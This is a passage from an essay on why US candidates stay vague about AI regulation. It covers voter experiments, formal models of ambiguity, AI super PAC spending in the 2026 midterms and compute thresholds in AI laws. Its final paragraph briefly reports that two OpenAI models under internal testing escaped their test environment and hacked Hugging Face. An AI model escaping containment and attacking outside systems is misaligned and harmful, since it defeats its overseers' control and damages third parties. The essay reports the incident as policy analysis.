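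When a horizontal bar showed the unclear party's position as a range of three points, people were indifferent between that party and a precise one. The unclear party won 49.5% of choices when the parties were placed randomly, 51.4% when both were centered on the same point and 50.1% when the voter was midway between them. This matches the American average, but Tiemann did not find the 64% or the 32% that made up that average. Respondents did look at the scale, since 84% picked the nearer party when both were precise. But about half chose the range even when the precise party's position exactly matched their own ideal, so they may not have seen the bar as a gamble.

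Tiemann then described the parties in words. One group read that a party's leaders had avoided taking positions on the main campaign issues and had not said what they would do if elected, and 25.1% chose that party over a precise rival. Another group read that a party had patched up a fight between two camps and that nobody knew which would prevail, and about 71% chose the precise rival.

It is hard to say how much of this is dislike of uncertainty. The descriptions contained unflattering information about character and competence, and Tiemann acknowledges that the design cannot separate a voter's worry about policy from a low opinion of the party. The analysis suggests that the low opinion accounts for most of the effect, because respondents gave distance about the same weight as before.

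In the comparison group, 40.2% of voters chose the unclear party when a written description placed it "at 3, 4, or 5" on the scale, or at the mirror-image positions on the right. If chance decided which side got the unclear party, as Tiemann describes, indifferent voters should have split about evenly, so the result suggests that even a well-defined range loses votes once someone describes it as unclear. Tiemann instead sees no penalty, because the center-right party won a similar 39.5% when both parties were precise.

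### A laboratory election

A laboratory experiment at the University of Vienna tested another explanation, which doesn't require voters to like risk or be loyal to a party. People often take their own views as a clue to what others think. When an outsider promises "real change", a left-wing voter may therefore conclude that the outsider is probably left-wing, and a right-wing voter may conclude that the outsider is probably right-wing.

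The 400 participants played candidates and voters, with colored balls standing for left, center and right. Candidates could commit to one color or promise "white or black", which meant either extreme but not the center. Nobody knew which extreme had more supporters, and candidates' own preferences came from the same pool as the voters'. Given the experiment's numbers, a voter at one extreme should have thought it about 65% likely that a candidate making the ambiguous promise was on the same side.

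Voters at the extremes chose the ambiguous candidate over a centrist 54% of the time when both candidates' preferences were unknown, and 63% when they knew one candidate was a centrist. Candidates at the extremes made the ambiguous promise in a little under 30% of cases under both conditions, so they used it less often than voters would have rewarded it.

The payoffs make the result weaker evidence than it seems. Voters at the extremes earned 15 points if their own side's policy won, 8 for the center and 5 for the opposite extreme. A coin flip between the extremes was worth 10 points on average, against a certain 8 for the center, so anyone who didn't mind risk had a reason to back the ambiguous candidate without any clever inference. The increase from 54% to 63% is better evidence, because the payoffs were the same in both versions.

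### European parties and the weight of the issue

Studies of real parties give mixed results. Somer-Topcu (2014), in *Everything to Everyone*, studied elections in nine Western European democracies and found that parties gained votes when they appealed broadly, and that voters saw such parties as closer to their own views. That matches the wishful reading in the American experiment. But a broad appeal here means tailoring messages to different groups, and each of those messages can be quite clear. It is also hard to rule out that parties already gaining support are the ones that appeal broadly.

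Bräuninger and Giger studied election manifestos from 14 Western European democracies over 25 years, using software that estimates a party's position, and how vague it is, from the wording. Platforms were vaguer where a party's core supporters and the wider public wanted different things. In their model, voters are risk-averse, so a vaguer platform always loses some of them, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence that vagueness wins elections. Party leaders in the model accept the loss because they also have to keep their own members happy.

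*Who refuses ambiguity* (2021) compared parties' positions with survey data on which issues voters cared about. Unlike Somer-Topcu, it found that parties lost support when they blurred their position on an issue, but only among people who considered that issue when voting. Blurring made no difference to support among everyone else.

A Dutch experiment, *Too Important to Ignore* (2022), measured the same effect more closely. Its 1,869 respondents had a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against six policy statements, including ones on refugees, the minimum wage and factory farming. Each further vote on the same statement took more credits than the last (five votes took 25), so people had to reveal what they cared about. They then chose between invented candidates from real parties. On each statement, a candidate agreed with them, disagreed with them or was vague.

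On issues a respondent cared little about, a vague candidate did almost as well as one who agreed with them. On the issues they cared about most, the vague candidate did worse than one who agreed but better than one who disagreed. People also stopped assuming that the vague candidate shared their view, though this explained only about a quarter of the penalty. The rest seems to have come from disliking vagueness itself.

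A candidate can't agree with every voter, but can side with the majority or stay vague. Let A, D and V be the chances that a voter picks a candidate who agrees with them, disagrees with them or is vague, and let a be the share of voters who hold the majority view. Siding with the majority wins a vote share of aA + (1 - a)D, while staying vague wins V, so vagueness does better when a is below (V - D)/(A - D). In the Dutch data, that threshold was about 80% for issues people didn't care about and about 55% for the issues they cared about most. By this arithmetic, a party seeking votes from the whole Dutch electorate should have been vague about factory farming, refugees and a referendum on EU membership, and clear about climate change and the minimum wage.

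These studies seem to disagree mostly because they differ in what was vague, whether voters knew the party, and how much they cared about the issue. Voters will probably forgive missing details when their own party gives a direction on a minor issue, but probably not when they learn that an unfamiliar party is dodging an important question. This is my interpretation and hasn't been tested, because none of these studies varied all three factors at once. The kind of vagueness also matters. Tiemann describes an experiment by Nasr on European integration, with 22,000 people in fourteen countries. According to *Too Important to Ignore*, vague statements did best in that experiment, while changing position and attacking opponents were likely to backfire.

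### Why support for AI regulation has not forced detail

Americans broadly favor regulating AI. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, cite a May 2025 survey of likely voters in which more than 70% wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. They also cite a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which the share favoring more regulation exceeded the share opposing it by 48 points. Between 48% and 74% were therefore in favor, depending on how many were undecided.

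Both polls predate the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Neither figure measures how many people would support a slowdown or choose an audit requirement over a disclosure law. A candidate can satisfy a majority like this by agreeing that government should be involved. That position is a direction, the second of the four levels of precision described earlier.

Suppose 70% of voters want regulators involved. The Dutch thresholds suggest that a candidate should stay vague if voters don't care much about the issue, because 70% is below the 80% threshold, and clearly side with the majority if they care a great deal, because 70% is well above 55%. But the 70% agree only on the direction. If 25% want disclosure laws, 25% want mandatory audits and 20% want licensing, no single duty has majority support, and a candidate who names one gives many supporters of regulation something to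 object to. This split is invented and the thresholds come from another country and other issues, but the example shows how candidates can have good reasons to avoid naming a specific duty even when a large majority wants regulation.

Salience is harder to judge. In March 2026 Sanders and Schneier thought that arguments about machines displacing humans had limited political salience, though they expected AI to become more important. They described data centers as the topic that already mattered locally. The lopsided ballot results in November fit that description, and candidates were most specific about data centers, as the salience studies would predict. But this is weak evidence that salience made candidates specific, because a moratorium is much easier to describe than an audit rule, and money from AI companies may discourage candidates from being precise about frontier models.

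Voters' own uncertainty probably also helps vague candidates. In the American experiment, people who were very sure of what they wanted were less willing to accept vagueness. Many people have a firm view on whether a data center should be built near their home, but probably fewer have one on whether an outside auditor should evaluate a company's safety plan or only check that the company follows it.

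The vague candidate in the American experiment resembles one who wants binding federal standards for frontier models without saying what they would require, because voters learn which direction the candidate favors but not how far they would go. The result does not cover the word "guardrails", which is compatible with nearly the whole scale. In the worked example, a candidate equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 would be worth -7.67 to the voter at 5, about as bad as a candidate firmly at 7.8. On the formula alone, a cautious voter should strongly prefer a rival who promises licensing at 7.

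Voters may never get to compare a vague candidate with a precise one, as participants in the experiments did, because in many races neither candidate has a precise position on frontier AI. Tiemann's respondents also read that the party was avoiding the question, but a voter who hears "guardrails" in a speech gets no such warning unless someone points out the evasion. In the 1984 Democratic primaries, Gary Hart did well with vague appeals until his rival Walter Mondale asked in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" Tomz and Van Houweling cite the episode as an example of how opponents can make vagueness hurt a candidate.

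Such a challenge may matter more in the contest for the 2028 Democratic nomination than in a general election. Primary candidates share a party, so the label gives none of them an edge, and a voter who assumes the best about one vague Democrat can do the same for the others. Tomz and Van Houweling didn't test a primary. They reasoned that if voters treated the contenders neutrally, as they treated candidates without party labels, vagueness still wouldn't hurt a candidate and would leave the winner free to take a moderate position later. This assumes that rivals don't challenge the vague candidate, but a rival who has already named a specific duty, as Ro Khanna did with certification in September, has an obvious reason to do so.

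## Donors and divided parties

Khanna's call for certification gave him an argument to use against vaguer rivals, but donors and factions within a candidate's own party also hear such statements, and they may want something different from what voters want. *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* (Alesina and Holden, 2008) explains how a candidate caught between voters and donors might end up vague. The AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms allows a rough check on whether that happens.

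### How a range can beat a point

Alesina and Holden place policies on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). A left-wing and a right-wing candidate each want the winner's policy to be close to their own favorite. Neither knows exactly where the median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate, will stand on election day, though the best guess is 0.5. Moving toward the middle raises a candidate's chance of winning but makes winning worth less to them, so both move only part of the way. In one example, candidates who favor 0.2 and 0.75 promise about 0.36 and 0.62.

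The model also includes two donors, one at each end of the line. Campaign money wins over undecided voters, which shifts the expected median toward the donor's side. If the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, a donation that shifts that range by 0.05 adds 10 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning. Donors give more when their candidate is close to them and the rival is far away, because they have more at stake, so candidates have a reason to move outward. If the donors are equally strong, both candidates take more extreme positions than they would without the money, but the donations cancel out and each candidate still wins half the time.

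Vagueness becomes useful when nobody is sure what a candidate favors. Suppose a left-wing candidate is equally likely to be an extremist at 0.1 or a moderate at 0.4. The candidate can announce a range of positions instead of a single one and, after winning, choose any policy within it. If the extremist and the moderate would both announce the same range, voters and donors can't tell them apart and treat the candidate as standing at the average, 0.25. This keeps an extremist from alarming the median voter and a moderate from disappointing donors. By the formula in the paper's example, with the opponent at 0.75, a known extremist wins 47.3% of the time, a known moderate wins 48.0%, and a candidate who could be either wins 50%.

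This result holds only if the extremist and the moderate both gain from the confusion, which requires the chance of winning to peak somewhere between them. Alesina and Holden prove that if the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, one of the two always prefers to stand out, so they no longer share a range. The shared range can survive if the chance of winning instead rises and then falls as the candidate moves toward the middle. But the worked example sets the two sides' donations equal, so the peak comes from the chosen formula, not from the donors' behavior. The model shows that vagueness toward donors could benefit candidates, but not how often it does.

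Primaries give candidates a reason to be vague even without donors. Suppose two left-wing candidates, who favor 0.2 and 0.3, compete for a nomination before the other party has picked its nominee. If both reveal what they favor, the winner has to run in the general election on that position, whoever the opponent is. If both announce the same range, the winner can see who the opponent is before deciding whether to stay vague. Each has an even chance of the nomination in both cases, so being vague doesn't hurt them in the primary. The advantage disappears if the candidates already know whom they would face. Nobody knows either party's nominee for 2028, so the Democrats who dodged Axios's question in August were in roughly the situation the model describes.

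Studies of House elections offer more support for the claim about primaries than for the claim about donors. In races without an incumbent from 1980 to 2010, Hall and Snyder (2015) found that more extreme candidates did slightly better in primaries, but moderates had a much larger advantage in general elections. A candidate who must win both therefore has good reason not to commit early. Meisels, in *Everything in Moderation*, used close primaries from 1980 to 2020 to compare extreme nominees with moderate ones. Extreme nominees raised about as much as moderates from both individuals and corporate committees, which is evidence against the idea that donors reward extremism.

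Neither study covers groups that spend on a single issue. Alesina and Holden expected such groups to pull candidates toward their position on that issue, perhaps without organized opposition, and gave the gun lobby as an example. In 2026, organized groups spent money on both sides of the AI issue.

### Two networks with overlapping aims

A super PAC is a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs and allied nonprofits led the spending on AI.

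Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The network says it and its affiliates have raised more than $140 million, but Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in federal filings. An affiliated nonprofit does not disclose its donors.

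Public First formed a few months later to counter it. The network wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First Action does not disclose its donors either, but it told CNBC it had raised $80 million by the end of June.

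The two networks fought each other hard, but their stated aims overlap. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some federal rules and protections for children. They disagree most about preemption, though Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, accepted that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, said that it would back candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A candidate who promises federal guardrails without saying more gives neither network a reason to object.

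AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By Sledge's analysis, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

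### The campaign against Alex Bores

More than two-fifths of the primary money, $21.3 million, went to the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he could hardly be vague about AI. Alesina and Holden observe that a long voting record takes away a candidate's room for ambiguity, while newcomers can still be vague, though donors may trust them less.

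An early attack ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But CNBC reported that Leading the Future supported the final law, after Governor Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

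Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. By Stan's count, Public First spent about $15 million for him, which puts the cost of the race slightly above Sledge's total. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on data centers, so the industry network did not get a critic of AI regulation in Bores's place.

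As of July, Citation Needed had recorded about $8 million in spending by Leading the Future against Democrats. That is roughly what the group spent against Bores alone, so it must have spent little or nothing against Lasher. Putting his name to a specific bill was apparently not enough to make Lasher a target. Bores, by contrast, had led the fight for the tougher text and had become the public face of the issue.

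Observers disagree about how the spending affected the race. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and Bores also had some $15 million in friendly spending, which could account for much of the rise. The Associated Press later said the attacks had helped defeat him. Neither account separates the effect of the attacks from that of the friendly spending or Lasher's own appeal.

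Bores's loss may matter mainly as a warning to other candidates. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' election spending, told NPR before the vote that a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. She thought the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates considering a position on AI rules. Bores similarly warned in June that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). But in October he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

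Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, turned the pressure to his advantage. He had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against AI super PAC money. He won his race for the state senate on the same day that Bores lost, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Spending, positions and results

AI money was a poor predictor of who won in November. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the AI money spent in support of Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

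The table compares money, positions and results in four races. The amounts come mostly from Stan and from White’s *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Position or record on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Bores lost |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against the Republican incumbent; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary | Rutinel sponsored a comprehensive state AI bill | Rutinel won |
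| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers wanted slower development and a "national security framework"; Abdul El-Sayed wanted a halt and a new agency | El-Sayed won |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout's website stressed that China must not win the AI race | Buckhout lost |

Two candidates with specific positions won and one lost, and two with vaguer positions lost. Four races cannot establish a pattern, especially since they were chosen because money and positions are both on record. Party can explain much of the result, since Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans whom either AI camp backed in the closest races lost.

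The networks' win rates are even less useful. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how groups like these raise their win rates by spreading small sums among candidates who would win anyway. Donations to safe incumbents could still influence what they say or do about AI in Congress, but win rates don't measure that.

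### Divisions inside each party

Republicans running in 2026 faced a president who opposed comprehensive federal regulation of AI and a public that wanted more regulation. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) cites a March poll in which 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The party's officeholders also disagreed over who should regulate. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", while DeSantis and Fiefia wanted states to write their own rules.

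Rogers tried to satisfy both sides by calling for a "national security framework" along with the slowdown. His position could sound like a safety policy to voters worried about AI and like a plan for competing with China to Trump supporters. El-Sayed tried to show that these two readings conflict by arguing that Rogers would put Trump's wishes ahead of Michigan's. As of mid-September, Rogers had not publicly replied.

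Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, promoted his lawsuits against social media companies and called for limits on how AI bots interact with minors. He took no position on the safety risks of the major AI companies' models, and his campaign did not answer ABC's specific questions about federal regulation. The two super PAC networks agree on child protection, so being specific about it was unlikely to offend any donor or faction.

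Democrats disagree about how far to go in regulating AI. Sanders and El-Sayed wanted to stop frontier development, and El-Sayed also wanted to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Khanna and Shapiro wanted development to continue under certification or outside checks. The party's more business-friendly wing gets less attention, but Leading the Future had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats by July. Ocasio-Cortez predicted that AI companies' money would prove "toxic" to the candidates who took it.

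The split reached individual districts. In California's 34th, Leading the Future backed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who faced the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC funded by tech workers, unions and parents, then targeted Gomez in a $1.2 million campaign against candidates with industry support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

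A phrase such as "comprehensive federal guardrails" can hold a coalition like this together. James Talarico, who beat Paxton in Texas, called for guardrails of that kind. Democrats who want a halt can treat them as a first step, supporters of audits can assume that audits are included, and business-minded Democrats can hope for one national rulebook in place of fifty. A promise of mandatory audits would have been too little for Democrats who want a halt and perhaps too much for the business-minded ones. A promise to override state laws would have angered those who trust California and New York more than Congress. Talarico was more forthcoming on AI and jobs, with a platform that covered job losses and tighter export controls on AI chips.

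Bräuninger and Giger found that European parties with divided audiences also wrote vaguer manifestos. But under the spatial formula, risk-averse members of any faction should still dislike a vague position. Such a position holds a coalition together only if members assume it is close to their own view, or if they care less about AI than about the other things that keep them in the party.

### Whether donors cause the vagueness

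Most voters want more AI regulation, so a 2026 candidate who depends on Leading the Future faces a conflict between donors and voters, much like the candidate in Alesina and Holden's model. Candidates backed by Public First don't face this conflict, because their donors also lean toward more regulation. If donors shape what candidates say, those who depend on Leading the Future should be vaguer.

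Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, paid for an ad that presented Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but not AI. The group also supported Buckhout and Jessica Steinmann, another House candidate in Texas, and all three candidates' websites made similar statements that China must not overtake the United States in AI, according to Kofsky (2026), in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*. Those statements indicate, at most, a general direction for AI policy. On the other side, Bores and Rutinel had both sponsored AI bills.

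But donors may have backed candidates for positions they already held. Bores had worked on the RAISE Act before a super PAC supported him, and Public First presumably backed him because of that work. Public First also rewarded sitting members of both parties with ads thanking them for their records on AI, and Public First Action sends candidates a questionnaire. Leading the Future may have picked candidates who already talked about AI only in terms of China.

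The networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, as Curi (2026) noted on election day in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. This was true of both Public First's side and the industry's. Donors can reward a candidate's position on AI without the candidate discussing it with voters.

Timing is the strongest evidence against donors as the main cause of vagueness. Most of the candidates in the Center for AI Policy's count said nothing about AI in August 2024, a year before Leading the Future existed. Technology executives were already giving to campaigns, but no network was threatening to spend millions against a candidate over an AI bill. In September 2026, after Bores had lost and while both networks still had money to spend, ambitious Democrats rushed to publish proposals. Bores's defeat did not silence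 them, though it may have had more effect on House candidates, for whom a few million dollars of attack ads is a bigger threat.

By autumn, industry money had also become a campaign target. Brockman withdrew $25 million from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A specific promise to regulate the industry may have been the easiest way for some candidates to show their independence from it.

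Public evidence that donors cause silence is mostly circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that large donations shape what officials do once elected, and it counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. By contrast, the political scientist David Primo told ABC in April that the groups were trying to persuade voters, not bribing anyone, and that this might be democracy working well. Neither argument shows that a particular candidate became vaguer because of a donation or the threat of an attack.

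A direct test would compare what candidates said about AI before and after a network spent for or against them, using similar candidates whom both networks ignored as a comparison group. The tallies by White, Sledge and Stan record dollars, races and results, but not what candidates said. The money is also hard to trace. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

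## Uncertainty, limited expertise and room to change course

Politicians have reasons to stay vague about AI besides donors and party divisions. They may not know which rules will make sense after an election, and may not want to commit to any of them in advance. Economists have modeled this wish for freedom in office in several ways, and they disagree about whether it harms voters.

### Freedom that serves the officeholder

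*The Politics of Ambiguity* (Alesina and Cukierman, 1987; journal version 1990) models an incumbent who wants to be re-elected but also has a preferred policy. The model has two terms with one election between them. Whoever holds office in the second term faces no further election and pursues their own preferred policy, so voters use the first term to guess what the incumbent would do in the second. Voters see only the results, which depend partly on luck, and not the decisions.

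Suppose the challenger is known to favor 0, the incumbent favors 0.8, and the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere from -1 to 1. If voters expect 0.8 from the incumbent, the incumbent wins only when the median voter is above 0.4, a 30% chance. If they expect 0.4, the chance rises to 40%. The incumbent would therefore like to seem more moderate, but cannot if voters can trace every result back to a decision and work out what the incumbent really wants. Looser procedures make results harder to trace, but they also make policy less accurate, which the incumbent dislikes. Alesina and Cukierman show that the electoral gain can outweigh this loss of accuracy, even when voters mildly dislike risk. If the incumbent cares only about winning and voters dislike risk, the incumbent prefers no ambiguity at all.

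Ambiguity in this model mainly means loose procedures, and the voluntary access scheme in the June 2026 executive order is a fair example. After a quiet year, a voter can't tell whether officials pressed the companies hard or everyone got lucky. Alesina and Cukierman also consider an incumbent who carries out policy accurately but is unclear about their own views, which is closer to what happens in a speech about guardrails. That incumbent has an even stronger reason to be vague, because vagueness doesn't make the policy less accurate.

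In *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, Aragonès and Neeman (1994) model candidates who have no favorite policy and would accept any ideology that wins, but who value freedom once in office. Candidates first choose an ideology in public, for example by entering a party's primary, and then decide how far from it they may stray. Winning is worth k + a², where k is the value of holding office and a is the distance the winner may move in either direction. Voters dislike vagueness and know how vague each candidate is, while candidates know only that the median voter's position is somewhere between 0 and 1.

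If k is above about 2.06, both candidates stand at 0.5 and promise exactly that. If k is below 1.33, they move apart, to -0.25 and 1.25, and become equally vague. Between those values, either outcome is possible. Vagueness hurts a candidate's chance of winning less when the candidates are farther apart, because more voters already have a clear favorite. Raising a² by 1 lowers that chance by 33 percentage points when the candidates are half a unit apart, but by 11 points when they are 1.5 units apart.

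The Michigan Senate race fits this model badly. The model predicts that candidates who take different positions will be equally vague, but Rogers was vague about frontier AI and El-Sayed was not. Perhaps Rogers valued the freedom to change course more than El-Sayed did, which the model doesn't allow for because it assumes both candidates have the same preferences.

### When discretion helps voters

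Voters in both models gain nothing from vague politicians and may be worse off with them. *Electoral ambiguity and political representation* (Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, 2017) changes one assumption by having the winner learn something important after taking office. Voters then want a representative who is free to act on it, but they worry that the representative will use that freedom to pursue a personal agenda.

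A worked example shows how the two concerns trade off. The right policy is equally likely to be anywhere from -1 to 1, and only the election winner learns where it is. The winner always wants to go further in one direction than voters do, by a fixed amount called the bias. Voters' loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the right one. The table gives their average loss under three kinds of promise.

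| Winner's bias | No limits | Best range for voters | One fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 (limit at 0.75) | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 (limit at 0.5) | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.28 (limit at 0.25) | 0.33 |

A fixed policy is a poor choice when the winner largely shares voters' aims, because it ignores everything learned later. When the winner is very biased, it is better than no limits. In every row, the best promise limits how far the winner can go in the direction of the bias and otherwise leaves them free. Kartik and colleagues cite real examples, such as Barack Obama's 2008 promise that no family earning under $250,000 would see a tax increase. It left most of tax policy open but ruled out what many voters feared from a Democrat.

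Candidates write their own promises, however, and competition doesn't make them choose the ones that are best for voters. Suppose a candidate with a bias of 0.25 faces a rival with a bias of 0.5 in the opposite direction. The rival's best offer leaves voters with a loss of 0.17. The more moderate candidate can therefore refuse all limits and still win with a loss to voters of 0.06, although a limit would have cut that to 0.05. This candidate wins by being more moderate, despite being vaguer than voters would like. In *Does fortune favour the vague in election campaigns?* (2017), an article for a general audience, the same three economists accepted some vagueness as efficient but thought its extent deserved cynicism.

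Voters who want strict AI rules and suspect that a candidate will be soft on the industry need the candidate to commit to a minimum. A promise of "at least a yearly outside audit for the largest developers" leaves the candidate free to go further if there is evidence of greater risk.

### What lawmakers know

This defense of vagueness assumes that officeholders will learn what they need to know, but Congress is not well equipped for that. It closed its technology advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019, but most members depend on their own staff. A House member can employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject and all district casework, so an aide who handles AI usually handles several other issues too.

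Some members know much more. Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a machine learning program in his seventies. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums in 2023 where senators could hear from executives, researchers and critics. These examples show that lawmakers can learn about AI if they want to, but not how much a typical member understands. Attending a forum is weak evidence of understanding.

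Lawmakers who have declined to commit often cite the state of the science. In August 2024, eight California members of Congress, including Ro Khanna, intervened against SB 1047, arguing in part that methods for testing AI models were too immature for the law to rely on. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls their intervention unusual. Newsom made a similar case when he vetoed the bill the following month, writing that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered and that rules had to adapt to a technology in its infancy.

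These reasons may well have been sincere, but they also suited the companies lobbying against the bill. One way to judge whether they were sincere is to look at what a politician does next. Someone who objects that testing is immature could vote to fund better tests or set a date to revisit the question. Khanna's call for certification came two years later, after a series of hacks.

Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use, so better staff would not have solved the whole problem. Lawmakers chose a computing threshold in 2023 and kept using it, though they could not check which later models would cross it.

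### The number that aged badly

Several laws and bills classify a model as a frontier model based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

| Law or bill | Line | Who could move it |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 (since revoked) | 10^26 | The Secretary of Commerce, who had to set and regularly update the criteria |
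| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The European Commission, which can also designate models below the line |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 and over $100 million in training costs | A state agency, for the computing figure, from 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule of January 2025 (since dropped) | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, through a new rule |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 10^26, counting later modifications | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |

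New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. The thresholds have different legal effects. In Europe, a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In California, the stricter duties also depend on whether the developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Many had used "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes that phrase and notes that the total includes the later training stage that uses reinforcement learning. Models need fewer operations mainly because better algorithms now get more capability out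 of each one.

A candidate who pledged in 2025 to vote for yearly audits of "every model trained on more than 10^26 operations" would have made an excellent pledge by the standards used so far, because it had a duty, a scope and a vote to check. Yet the candidate could have kept it fully while most of the Claude models released in 2026 were exempt from the audits. A rival who had promised audits for "the most capable models", which sounds vaguer, would have had to support auditing the ones that advanced the frontier. This is the best argument for leaving some details out of a promise.

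The pledge would still have had some value. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have crossed the threshold, and estimated that one of them used about three times that amount. Kaplan's figures also cover only one company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. Other developers' best models may therefore still be above 10^26.

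Lowering the threshold brings different problems. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to 10^25 in a draft federal bill he attributed to Anthropic, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he argued that 10^25 was about 100 times below what leading models used, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's article, published four days later, undercut that comparison, at least for most Claude models.

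Sacks's other point, about the growing number of companies above the threshold, has better support. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise the threshold over time. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some of the most capable models while catching many far less capable ones, and a candidate who proposes a specific number becomes responsible for both errors.

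### What a better number would not have fixed

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it voluntarily. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

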